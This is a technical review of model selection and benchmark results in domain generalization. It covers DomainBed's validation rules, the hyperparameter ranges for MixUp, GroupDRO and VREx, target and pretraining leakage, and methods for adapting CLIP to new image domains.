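DomainBed implements three rules for choosing a model. The simplest, source validation, trains on 80% of the images from each source domain, pools the remaining 20%, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. It needs no extra training runs and can also be used to choose the checkpoint at which to stop training. It assumes that the target resembles the source domains. If a shortcut works in every source domain, as colour does in Colored MNIST, a model that uses it will also do well on the pooled images.

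Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the real task by testing models on domains they weren't trained on. With three source domains, one trains three models for each setting, leaving out a different domain each time, and measures each model's accuracy on the domain left out. One then trains a final model on all three domains, using the setting with the highest average accuracy. This assumes that the source and target domains are all drawn from a wider population of domains. The best setting for two training domains also may not be the best for three. With only two source domains, each cross-validation model trains on a single domain. The variance of the domain risks, which VREx penalises, is then zero whatever the value of β, and GroupDRO has only one weight, so cross-validation can't tune either method.

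Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled images from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use it to estimate how much a better selection rule could improve accuracy, but do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. To limit the advantage of using target labels, they test each setting on the target domain only once, at the end of training, which rules out early stopping. They tried limiting the number of target images instead, but the results varied too much. Because of the single test, an oracle score is not a strict upper bound and can be lower than the score from source validation.

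Krueger and colleagues, who developed VREx, suggested tuning on all the domains of a different dataset and reusing the settings. How well this works depends on how closely related the two datasets are. Reusing β is especially risky because the strength of the VREx penalty depends on the size of the losses, which differs between datasets.

### Settings and search ranges

The table lists the defaults and ranges that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2020 for a ResNet-50. DomainBed draws most values uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1. The 2020 version of DomainBed did not include VREx, so the VREx rows show the values for Invariant Risk Minimization, which also has a penalty weight and a warm-up period.

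| Method | Setting | Default | Search range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 to 0.0003 |
| All | Batch size | 32 | 8 to 45 |
| All | Weight decay | 0 | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| All | Dropout | 0 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |
| MixUp | α | 0.2 | 1 to 10,000 as printed |
| GroupDRO | η | 0.01 | 0.1 to 10 as printed, 0.001 to 0.1 in the code |
| VREx (values for IRM) | β | 100 | 0.1 to 100,000 |
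| VREx (values for IRM) | Warm-up steps | 500 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Learned prompt (CoOp) | Number of vectors | 16 | 4 and 16 compared |

The printed ranges for α and η are probably misprints, since neither includes the default and each is identical to the range in a neighbouring row of the published table. For η, a line of code in the same paper gives 0.001 to 0.1, which does include the default. The printed range for α makes little sense because it would put α above 100 in half of the trials, hundreds of times the values that worked best on ImageNet. If DomainBed did use this range, its results understate what MixUp can do.

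Across the code's range for η, GroupDRO goes from barely reweighting the domains to putting almost all the weight on one. If one domain's loss stays 0.1 above another's for 2,500 updates, the length of training in DomainBed's example of a new dataset, the harder domain ends up with 1.3 times the weight of the easier one at η = 0.001 and 12 times at η = 0.01. At η = 0.1, the harder domain has practically all the weight.

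DomainBed's search range for weight decay may put GroupDRO at a disadvantage. The search stops at 0.01, but GroupDRO's largest gains on Waterbirds and CelebA came with a coefficient of 1.0 or 0.1, or with early stopping. The coefficients are only roughly comparable, because the effect of weight decay also depends on the optimiser. Source validation can still lead to early stopping, but only if pooled accuracy is higher earlier in training.

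DomainBed's published comparisons do not include prompt learning. Anyone who adds it has to search over the prompt's length, learning rate and number of epochs (passes through the training data). The learning rates in the table are for fine-tuning a whole network, so they are a poor guide for a prompt of a few thousand numbers. Even with CLIP frozen, a prompt can overfit if trained for too many epochs.

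### The 2020 DomainBed study

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven datasets, with each domain in turn as the target. The datasets were the five standard ones, Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, whose domains are handwritten digits turned by different angles. They tried 20 random settings per method and target and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

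All the methods shared the same implementation. On the five standard datasets, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the images were augmented with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale. The batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using statistics from each batch, were frozen because these statistics differ between domains. The table shows percentage accuracy with source validation.

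| Dataset | ERM | MixUp | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.9 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 | 48.9 | 47.0 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 39.6 | 33.7 |
| Average | 67.0 | 67.1 | 65.5 |

MixUp and ERM are practically tied. GroupDRO is 1.5 points behind, but it would trail ERM by only 0.4 points without DomainNet.

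On DomainNet, GroupDRO was worse than ERM on every target. The gap was 9 to 11 points on clipart, paintings, real photographs and sketches, 4.0 points on quickdraw and 2.1 on infograph. As suggested in the GroupDRO section, the method might concentrate on the quickdraw doodles. This can't be the whole explanation, because GroupDRO was also worse when quickdraw was the target and therefore absent from training. In that case, it may have concentrated on infograph, the next hardest domain.

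MixUp's gain on TerraIncognita comes from a single camera site, L100, where it reached 60.6% accuracy compared with ERM's 50.8%. Across the other three sites, it was about a point worse on average. Its gain on OfficeHome is more convincing because accuracy rose on all four targets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's main conclusion was that a carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the specialised methods. Published scores on PACS had ranged from 69% to 84%, and their ERM reached 85.7%. They attribute this to the larger network, image augmentation and tuning, and note that the competing methods might also improve with the same changes.

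A later test supports the importance of the network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz replaced the ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18, and ERM's average over seven datasets dropped by almost four points. That average includes the two datasets of digits, which use a different network. On the five standard datasets, the drop was 5.3 points, several times larger than any lead that MixUp, GroupDRO or VREx had over ERM on those datasets. *ERM++* (2023) also reports that better use of the training data and other changes to ordinary training improved ERM by over 5% on five datasets.

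### Adding VREx and comparing the rules

The 2021 version of the study covers 14 methods, including VREx, and 58,000 trained models. The table shows accuracy in percent with source validation, followed by the standard error over three repetitions.

| Dataset | ERM | MixUp | GroupDRO | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 77.4 ± 0.6 | 76.7 ± 0.6 | 78.3 ± 0.2 |
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 84.4 ± 0.8 | 84.9 ± 0.6 |
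| OfficeHome | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 66.4 ± 0.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 47.9 ± 0.8 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 46.4 ± 0.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 39.2 ± 0.1 | 33.3 ± 0.2 | 33.6 ± 2.9 |

VREx has the same weakness as GroupDRO. It matches ERM on the first four datasets but is more than seven points behind on DomainNet, where its results also vary a lot between repetitions.

The standard errors understate the uncertainty in the results. GroupDRO's accuracy on TerraIncognita fell from 47.0% in the first version of the study to 43.2% in the second, although the standard errors were only 0.3 and 1.1 points. Its accuracy with sketches as the PACS target rose from 72.1% to 78.3%, according to the per-domain results in *Sharpness Aware Gradient Matching* (2023). Software changes may explain part of this, but three repetitions are too few to estimate the variation well. A difference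 of one or two points between methods on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The next table shows the averages under each selection rule. The first number in each cell is the average over all seven datasets, and the second is the average over the five standard ones.

| Selection rule | ERM | MixUp | GroupDRO | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 66.6 / 63.3 | 66.7 / 63.4 | 64.8 / 60.7 | 65.6 / 61.9 |
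| Leave one domain out | 63.2 / 61.6 | 63.8 / 63.0 | 62.7 / 60.9 | 60.6 / 58.7 |
| Oracle | 68.7 / 65.0 | 69.0 / 65.4 | 67.9 / 63.3 | 68.2 / 62.5 |

VREx beats GroupDRO with source validation but scores about two points lower than GroupDRO with leave-one-domain-out validation. With oracle selection, VREx is ahead over seven datasets only because it reaches 67.0% on the Colored MNIST digit dataset. It reaches 51.8% there with source validation, which fails to select the good settings. On DomainNet, VREx scored 3.5 points lower with oracle selection than with source validation, possibly because oracle selection uses only models from the end of training.

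MixUp has a small lead over ERM in every row. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM for any method. They also state that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average, but CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of the features similar across domains, led by 1.8 points when the selection rule left out one domain. Its lead was 0.9 points with source validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend either ERM or CORAL to practitioners.

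Choosing models by source validation mostly gave better results than leaving out one domain, even though leaving out a domain is closer to the real task. For ERM, most of the difference across seven datasets comes from Colored MNIST, which has two source domains, so leaving one out leaves only one to train on. On the five standard datasets, the difference is 1.7 points for ERM and 0.4 for MixUp.

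Among the five standard datasets, the selection rule matters most on TerraIncognita. ERM scored 41.4% there with leave-one-domain-out validation, 46.1% with source validation and 53.0% with oracle selection. With source validation, the four methods' scores on this dataset differed by less than five points. Better selection could therefore improve accuracy on a new wildlife camera more than switching between these methods.

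### Leaks from the target and from pretraining

Target data can influence the results even when a paper uses source validation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, point out that researchers can choose the hyperparameter search range after seeing which values do well on the benchmark's targets. The random search then draws only from values already known to do well on those targets.

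They estimated the possible gain by comparing oracle selection with source validation on DomainNet and NICO++. NICO++ has 88,866 photographs in 60 classes, and its domains are contexts such as grass, water and dim light. With grass, outdoor and water scenes as the targets, average accuracy was 74.3% with source validation and 75.5% with oracle selection of separate settings for each target. Across the four groups of targets they tested, the gain ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points. The largest gain is close to MixUp's largest average lead over ERM in the table above, 1.4 points.

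The advantage shrinks when the same settings must work for several targets. Yu and colleagues found that it fell by between 35% and 79% with three targets at once. They therefore recommend testing every trained model on more than one target domain. This is easy on DomainNet, which has six domains, but on PACS a second target would leave only two source domains.

Yu and colleagues are also concerned about information from pretraining. They compared a linear probe with full fine-tuning on a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled ImageNet images. On OfficeHome, the linear probe was more accurate on unseen domains (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, the two were about equal for photographs (97.7% and 97.4%), but the linear probe was much less accurate for sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). The linear probe generally did better on domains that resembled ImageNet, as measured by the distance between image features.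 Yu and colleagues conclude that high scores on such domains come largely from pretraining, and that a method could improve its score just by preserving the pretrained features.

Yu and colleagues recommend comparing methods on networks trained from scratch or pretrained without labels. With one such network, MoCo-v2, the linear probe fell to 43.4% on OfficeHome and fine-tuning to 57.3%, so the linear probe lost its advantage. This is limited evidence of a leak, because features learned without labels may be harder for a linear classifier to use, whatever the target domain. The TerraIncognita results also fit the leak explanation poorly. The dataset consists of real photographs, which Yu and colleagues expect to resemble ImageNet, but fine-tuning beat the linear probe there by more than ten points on average.

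Given these results, the number of trainable layers is another setting to choose when adapting CLIP. The right number depends on the target, but source validation may favour the model that fits the source domains most closely, as it would have with the prompts trained on ImageNet.

### GroupDRO's step size on a larger model

In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) show how much the step size η can matter on a modern backbone. They used GroupDRO to fine-tune DINOv3, a Vision Transformer with 306 million parameters, and tried three values of η on four scientific datasets. DINOv3 learned from images alone, so the results may not carry over to CLIP. The table also shows their result for ordinary fine-tuning. Each dataset is scored with a different measure, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

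| Dataset and measure | Groups | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW (satellite images), worst-group accuracy | 16 years | 44.2 | 46.4 | 43.7 | 40.5 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), F1 at new sites | 243 camera sites | 26.1 | 22.4 | 9.3 | 43.4 |
| Human Protein Atlas (cell images), F1 | 35 cell lines | 52.6 | 52.1 | 52.5 | 52.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays), AUROC | 5 view positions | 80.0 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 80.7 |

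F1 combines the share of a class's images that the model finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are right. AUROC measures how well the model ranks images with a condition above images without it.

No single step size was best on all four datasets. Step size made almost no difference on the cell images, but on the wildlife images the score fell by almost two-thirds between η = 0.01 and η = 1. Many of the 243 camera sites have very few pictures, and Gardès and colleagues explain that large steps make the weights unstable when groups are small and uneven. On three of the datasets, the smallest of the three values was best, and ordinary fine-tuning was at least as good. This suggests that the best η for those datasets may be close to zero, where GroupDRO becomes ERM with equally weighted groups. These are test scores, so choosing η from the table would be oracle selection.

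The choice of groups is another setting to tune. On FMoW, grouping by region instead of year lowered the best worst-group accuracy from 46.4% to 44.6%. On the cell images, grouping by 1,457 laboratory plates instead of 35 cell lines lowered the best score from 52.6 to 50.8. PACS has an obvious set of groups, but a collection of photographs with dates, places and camera models can be divided in many ways, and each grouping adds to the search.

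Gardès and colleagues chose checkpoints for iWildCam and FMoW using validation images from outside the training distribution. Someone with hundreds of camera sites can reserve some for validation without losing much training variety. With only three source domains, reserving one removes a third of the styles, so cross-validation is more practical.

### A procedure for three source domains

Suppose the source domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the model must work on a style that is not yet known. We want to choose among MixUp, GroupDRO, VREx and a learned prompt, with ERM and zero-shot CLIP as baselines.

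1. Fix the search ranges, the number of trials and the wording of the zero-shot prompt in advance. Give every trained candidate the same number of trials, such as 20.
2. Decide which parameters to train, and use the same ones for ERM, MixUp, GroupDRO and VREx. Train the learned prompt with the ordinary ERM loss.
3. For each setting, train three models: one without photographs, one without paintings and one without cartoons. Record each model's accuracy on the missing domain at regular intervals.
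4. Average the three accuracies for each setting and number of updates, and keep the best combination for each candidate. Score zero-shot CLIP on the same images.
5. Repeat the best setting of the leading method and the best setting of ERM with two new random seeds. The winner of 20 trials is likely to be partly lucky, and the repeats show how much of its lead remains.
6. Keep the simpler baseline unless the lead is larger than the variation between seeds and appears on more than one missing domain. Then train the chosen model on all three domains for the number of updates that worked best in step 4.

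Step 3 uses leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, even though source validation did better in DomainBed. On these three domains, a fine-tuned CLIP may reach such high validation accuracy that source validation can hardly separate the candidates. The two selection rules can also disagree. In an invented example, VREx scores 97.8% on the pooled source images and ERM 97.5%, but on held-out domains VREx averages 94.0% and ERM 95.0%. Source validation would choose VREx, while cross-validation would choose ERM. Cross-validation is more relevant because the model has to work on a new style, though it is noisier and its models have seen only two styles.

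The table counts the training runs with 20 trials per method, before the repeats in step 5. Zero-shot CLIP needs none.

| Selection rule | Runs per setting | Four methods | Four methods and ERM | Labelled target images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 1 | 80 | 100 | no |
| Leave one domain out | 3 | 241 | 301 | no |
| Oracle | 1 | 80 | 100 | yes |

The extra run in the second row is the final training on all three domains. If the leading method is not ERM, the repeats add 12 runs (two candidates × three missing domains × two seeds), for a total of 313. Repeating the entire search three times, as DomainBed does, would take 903 runs.

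The compute a run needs depends on what it trains. With a frozen image encoder and no random augmentation, one can compute the image vectors once and reuse them for every linear probe trained with ERM, GroupDRO or VREx. A learned prompt can use the same stored vectors, but training it still requires running the text encoder at each update. Pixel-level MixUp creates new images throughout training, so every blend has to pass through the image encoder. If 301 runs of full fine-tuning would take too much compute, cutting the search to 10 trials per method reduces the total to 151 and keeps the comparison fair.

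## Results with CLIP as the backbone

In *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare many CLIP adaptation methods with ERM and zero-shot CLIP, using the ViT-B/16 image encoder. The table shows some of their scores, in percent. PADG is their own method. CLIP-LoRA freezes CLIP's weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. The last column leaves out TerraIncognita.

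| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 96.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 33.4 | 57.5 | 70.2 | 79.4 |
| ERM | 93.7 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 72.2 | 77.2 |
| CoOp | 96.2 | 77.6 | 83.9 | 48.8 | 59.8 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| MaPLe | 96.5 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 50.2 | 59.5 | 74.4 | 80.4 |
| DPL | 97.3 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 52.6 | 56.7 | 75.0 | 80.6 |
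| CLIP-LoRA | 97.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 55.7 | 58.4 | 75.6 | 80.6 |
| PADG | 97.8 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 78.7 | 83.6 |

ERM averages 2.0 points more than zero-shot CLIP but does worse on three of the five datasets, by 2.5 points on PACS, 3.5 on OfficeHome and 3.7 on DomainNet. Its higher average comes mainly from TerraIncognita, where it leads by 18.9 points. Without TerraIncognita, CoOp's 3.1-point lead over zero-shot CLIP disappears, and CLIP-LoRA's shrinks from 5.5 points to 1.3.

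Cheng and colleagues suspect that zero-shot CLIP does badly on the wildlife pictures partly because the names of rare animals, such as bobcat, get text vectors too close to those of common ones, such as cat. A result in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. A linear probe on the same image encoder, kept frozen, reached 57.3% on TerraIncognita. CLIP's image vectors therefore contain much of the information needed to tell the animals apart, but matching them to the text vectors of the class names doesn't use it well.

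Like GroupDRO, PADG trains against a worst case. It first uses a large language model to describe what stays the same about each class across domains, such as a horse's shape, and what varies, such as its colour. These descriptions guide the training of text prompts, which then guide prompts in the image encoder. PADG also alters the style of the training images by rescaling their internal features. It searches for the style changes that raise the loss most, within a limited distance of the original data, and trains the image vectors to stay the same under them. Unlike GroupDRO, which can only reweight existing domains, this search can produce new styles, though only ones near the source data. An earlier version of the method without the worst-case step averaged 77.8%, so the step seems to add about 0.9 points.

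### Copied and repeated results

These scores don't all come from one experiment. The rows for zero-shot CLIP and DPL are identical to those in *CLIPood* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which took its DPL scores from the original DPL paper. The ERM row is different. Shu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP themselves and got much better results, as the table shows.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | ERM, in Cheng and colleagues | ERM, in Shu and colleagues | CLIPood |
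|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.2 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| VLCS | 81.7 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| OfficeHome | 82.0 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 33.4 | 52.3 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| DomainNet | 57.5 | 53.8 | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| Average | 70.2 | 72.2 | 76.7 | 78.6 |

In this version, ERM nearly matches zero-shot CLIP on PACS and beats it on the other four datasets. Its average is also higher than the averages for CoOp, DPL and CLIP-LoRA in the first table. So full fine-tuning doesn't always make CLIP worse on new domains. Shu and colleagues initialised the classifier with the text embeddings of the class names and used a default learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of DomainBed's. Either choice could explain part of the improvement.

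Copying scores from earlier papers can reverse a ranking. MIRO, which keeps the fine-tuned features close to CLIP's original ones, scored 54.0% on DomainNet in its own paper. It looks harmful next to the new ERM result of 59.9%. When Shu and colleagues ran MIRO with their own code, it scored 61.3%, 1.4 points better than ERM.

Even the zero-shot baseline varies between papers, although it involves no training. Lyou and colleagues list 49.7% for zero-shot CLIP on DomainNet, 7.8 points below the figure above, possibly because the prompts are worded differently. The error margins in Cheng and colleagues' table are suspiciously uniform (±0.1 on all five datasets for ERM and ±0.0 on all five for CLIP-LoRA), so they don't help in judging such differences.

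### How fine-tuning can damage features

Fine-tuning usually begins with a good image encoder and an untrained linear classifier. Write w_c for the classifier's weights for class c. The gradient of one image's loss with respect to its image vector v is

$$\sum_c \left(P(c \mid x) - [c=y]\right) w_c$$

If the weights w_c are random, the first updates push the image vectors in arbitrary directions. The encoder changes to suit a bad classifier while the classifier is still learning.

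An invented example shows why this hurts performance on a new domain. Suppose a source image has inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and a target image has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The pretrained encoder computes v = ax₁ + bx₂ with a = b = 1, so both images have the feature v = 1. The classifier outputs wv, and the right answer is 1 in both domains. If the encoder is frozen, training on the source gives w = 1, which is also right on the target.

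Suppose we now train a and w together, starting from w = 0 and taking small steps to reduce the squared error. Both grow until their product is 1, at a = 1.27 and w = 0.79, which makes the source output exactly right. Training on the source image doesn't change b, so b is still 1 and the target output is only 0.79. The encoder, which treated the two domains alike before training, now treats them differently.

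LP-FT avoids this by training a linear probe first. In the example, training the probe gives w = 1, so the error is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Starting from the text vectors of the class names, as Shu and colleagues did, has a similar effect without a separate training stage. With real images, a probe never fits the source data perfectly, so fine-tuning will still change the encoder, but it should change it less.

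Freezing both encoders prevents this kind of damage, but accuracy can still fall. Cheng and colleagues trained on one PACS domain at a time and tested on the other three, using CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. When trained only on photographs, CoOp averaged 72.1%, compared with 86.1% for zero-shot CLIP on the same three test domains. When trained only on sketches, it averaged 74.0%, compared with 94.1%. When trained only on art paintings, it beat zero-shot CLIP by 0.7 points. The prompts trained on ImageNet photographs did far better on other styles, possibly because they had to separate 1,000 classes instead of seven.

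### Staying close to the pretrained model

Other methods train the encoder but limit how much it changes. WiSE-FT does this with the weight averaging described in the MixUp section. MIRO adds a training penalty that is large when the original features are hard to recover from the new ones. SWAD averages many checkpoints from a single training run, which smooths out the differences between them but doesn't specifically pull the weights towards the original model. FLYP fine-tunes with CLIP's own contrastive loss.

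Shu and colleagues ran these methods on DomainNet with shared code. The second column gives ERM's accuracy on each target domain, and the other columns give each method's difference from ERM in percentage points.

| Target domain | ERM | WiSE-FT | LP-FT | MIRO | MIRO with SWAD | FLYP with WiSE-FT | CLIPood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 76.3% | +0.5 | −1.2 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
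| Infograph | 47.8% | +1.7 | +3.9 | +3.2 | +3.8 | +4.1 | +6.9 |
| Painting | 68.1% | +1.3 | +2.6 | +2.8 | +3.2 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| Quickdraw | 19.7% | +0.4 | −3.5 | −0.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| Real | 80.9% | +0.8 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +1.6 | +3.4 | +4.8 |
| Sketch | 66.5% | +0.7 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +3.4 |
| Average | 59.9% | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +3.6 |

All of these methods beat ERM on average, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. For most of them, the gain is largest on infographics. On quickdraw the gain is never more than a point, and LP-FT is 3.5 points worse than ERM. Zero-shot CLIP classifies only 13.8% of these doodles correctly, so there is less in it worth preserving. The pattern is the same on TerraIncognita, where CLIPood is half a point below ERM. Staying close to CLIP is likely to help when CLIP already handles the target kind of image well, but a user can't always know that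 in advance.

### What contributes to CLIPood's score

CLIPood combines weight averaging with the text-based loss from the MixUp section, so there is no separate classifier to train. The loss in effect adds a margin to the score of every wrong class c:

$$0.3\left(1 - T_y\cdot T_c\right)$$

where T_y is the text vector of the correct class. If "horse" and "zebra" had a cosine similarity of 0.9 and "horse" and "guitar" one of 0.7, the margins would be 0.03 and 0.09. A horse image would have to score 0.03 higher for "horse" than for "zebra" before the loss treated the two as even equally likely. Unrelated classes need a larger gap, which is meant to preserve the relations between classes that CLIP learned from text.

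The weight averaging covers every step of training, from the original model θ₀ to the final one θ_T:

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t\theta_t}{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\alpha_t}$$

The weight α_t is the density of a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution at (t + 0.5)/(T + 1). This density is high at both ends and low in the middle, so the first and last tenths of training each get about 20% of the total weight. In a run of 5,000 steps, the original model gets only 0.6%, but the models from the next few hundred steps should still be close to it. The more common exponential moving average gives almost all the weight to recent steps, so the original model contributes almost nothing. CLIPood keeps a running average, which requires storing one extra copy of the model.

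Shu and colleagues tested the parts of CLIPood on DomainNet. Replacing its weight-averaging rule with WiSE-FT lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 62.7%, and replacing it with SWAD lowered it to 62.3%. Reducing the margin coefficient from 0.3 to 0.01, which nearly removes the margin, gave 62.9%. This is still 3.0 points above ERM, so the margin accounts for only a small part of CLIPood's lead. The rest must come mostly from comparing images with text vectors during training and from averaging weights in some form. The margin seems to matter more when the test also includes new classes, where Shu and colleagues report a gain of 1.2 points on DomainNet.

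The method isn't very sensitive to its settings. Across five margin coefficients from 0.01 to 1, accuracy stayed between 61.8% and 63.5%, and across five shapes of the Beta distribution it stayed between 63.0% and 63.7%. These are test scores, and the chosen coefficient of 0.3 was the best of the five, so the DomainNet result may be slightly too high. The experiments on all the other datasets used the same coefficient.

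After training on 16 ImageNet photographs per class, CLIPood averaged 60.4% accuracy over the four ImageNet variants, compared with 57.2% for zero-shot CLIP, 57.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 59.9% for CoCoOp. Oh and colleagues had fine-tuned the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder on the same number of photographs, and the average fell by almost six points. The two experiments differ in more than the encoder, but they show again that the harm from fine-tuning depends heavily on how it is done.

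### MixUp, GroupDRO and VREx

The main CLIP comparisons by Cheng et al., Shu et al. and Lyou et al. don't include MixUp, GroupDRO or VREx, so they can't show how the three methods would rank on a CLIP backbone with equally good tuning. Mixup-CLIPood is the closest to a test of MixUp, but its extra loss differs from the usual MixUp loss. GroupDRO clearly improves CLIP's results on Waterbirds and CelebA, but all the test groups in those datasets also occur in training.

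In Cheng and colleagues' table, CoOp scores 73.3%, GroupDRO 60.7% and VREx 61.9%, but most of the gap between CoOp and the two older methods reflects the backbone. The GroupDRO and VREx scores come from DomainBed, which used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In the same table, ERM rises from 63.9% with the ResNet-50 to 72.2% with CLIP, and it reaches 76.7% in Shu and colleagues' experiment.

Small differences in accuracy may not reflect differences between the methods. In the single-source test on PACS, ERM scored 66.9%, GroupDRO 65.2% and VREx 64.3%, almost certainly with networks that lacked CLIP's pretraining. If each run treated its source domain as a single group, GroupDRO and VREx should be identical to ERM, so the gaps of 1.7 and 2.6 points must come from tuning or chance.

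Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran the closest thing to a controlled test on several backbones, before most work on adapting CLIP. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, they fine-tuned seven pretrained models with ERM, MixUp and GroupDRO, using a separate grid search for each setting. They did not test CLIP or VREx. The models were ResNet-50s and ViT-B/16s pretrained on ImageNet, some with labels and some without. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images. The table shows accuracy on DomainNet, in percent.

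| Backbone | Pretraining | ERM | MixUp | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, labels | 40.9 | 39.2 | 33.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, no labels (MoCo) | 44.2 | 41.6 | 35.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 49.8 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, labels | 47.7 | 47.3 | 42.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, no labels (MoCo) | 47.5 | 46.7 | 37.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, no labels (MAE) | 43.6 | 41.6 | 31.7 |
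| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k, labels | 47.4 | 47.8 | 40.8 |

The first row matches DomainBed's published scores exactly and was probably copied from them. GroupDRO was 5 to 12 points worse than ERM on DomainNet with all seven backbones, so its poor performance there is not specific to one network. MixUp was worse than ERM with six of the seven, though by less than a point with two of them. ERM's own accuracy varied by up to 8.9 points across backbones.

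Results differed on other datasets. Averaged over the seven backbones, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.5% with ERM, 83.9% with MixUp and 88.0% with GroupDRO. On wildlife pictures from new camera sites, F1 scores were 35.4 with ERM, 36.0 with MixUp and 18.0 with GroupDRO. Liu and colleagues conclude that GroupDRO suits small datasets. The number of groups could also explain the difference, since Waterbirds has four and the wildlife data have 323 camera sites. Under either explanation, these results give little reason to expect GroupDRO to help CLIP on DomainNet or at new camera sites.

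### Whether gains shrink on stronger backbones

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that developed PPA) gives a theoretical reason why domain information might matter less on a stronger backbone. If the same classifier is optimal in every domain, knowing the domain can't reduce the lowest achievable error, but it can help a model too simple to represent that classifier.

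In one example, inputs from the first domain lie between 0 and 2, and the class changes at 1. Inputs from the second lie between 4 and 6, and the class changes at 5. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so it gets half of one domain wrong. If it is also given the domain, it can use a different threshold for each and classify every input correctly. A more flexible model doesn't need the domain, because it can learn both thresholds from the inputs alone.

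To test this on PACS, they trained linear probes on frozen image features, with and without a short description of the domain such as "a pencil sketch". They appended the description's text vector to the image vector. In a linear classifier, this shifts each class's score by an amount that is the same for every image in a domain. The table shows average accuracy on the target domains, in percent.

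| Encoder family | Small model | Small, with description | Large model | Large, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.0 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| DINOv3 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 95.4 | 96.2 |

The gain is smaller on the large model in all three families, as the theory predicts, but the large models also have fewer errors left to correct. With DINOv3, the description removed similar shares of the errors on the small and large models (19% and 17%). Using the larger encoder helped more, adding between 3.6 and 8.5 points. With CLIP's large encoder, the plain linear probe equalled PromptStyler's 98.6%, which Zhu and colleagues quote as the best published result. PACS can therefore no longer separate good methods on an encoder of that size.

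Lyou and colleagues compared several methods on three backbones. The first row below gives the accuracy of a linear probe, and the other rows show how far each method was above or below it, in percentage points. All figures are averages over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. They exclude DomainNet because some of its scores are missing.

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
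|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 69.8% | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| MIRO | +1.6 | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| CLIPood | +0.4 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| RISE | +4.0 | +3.5 | −4.6 |
| VL2V | +3.7 | +8.0 | +1.4 |
| Text-anchored bottleneck | +9.6 | +10.7 | +8.9 |

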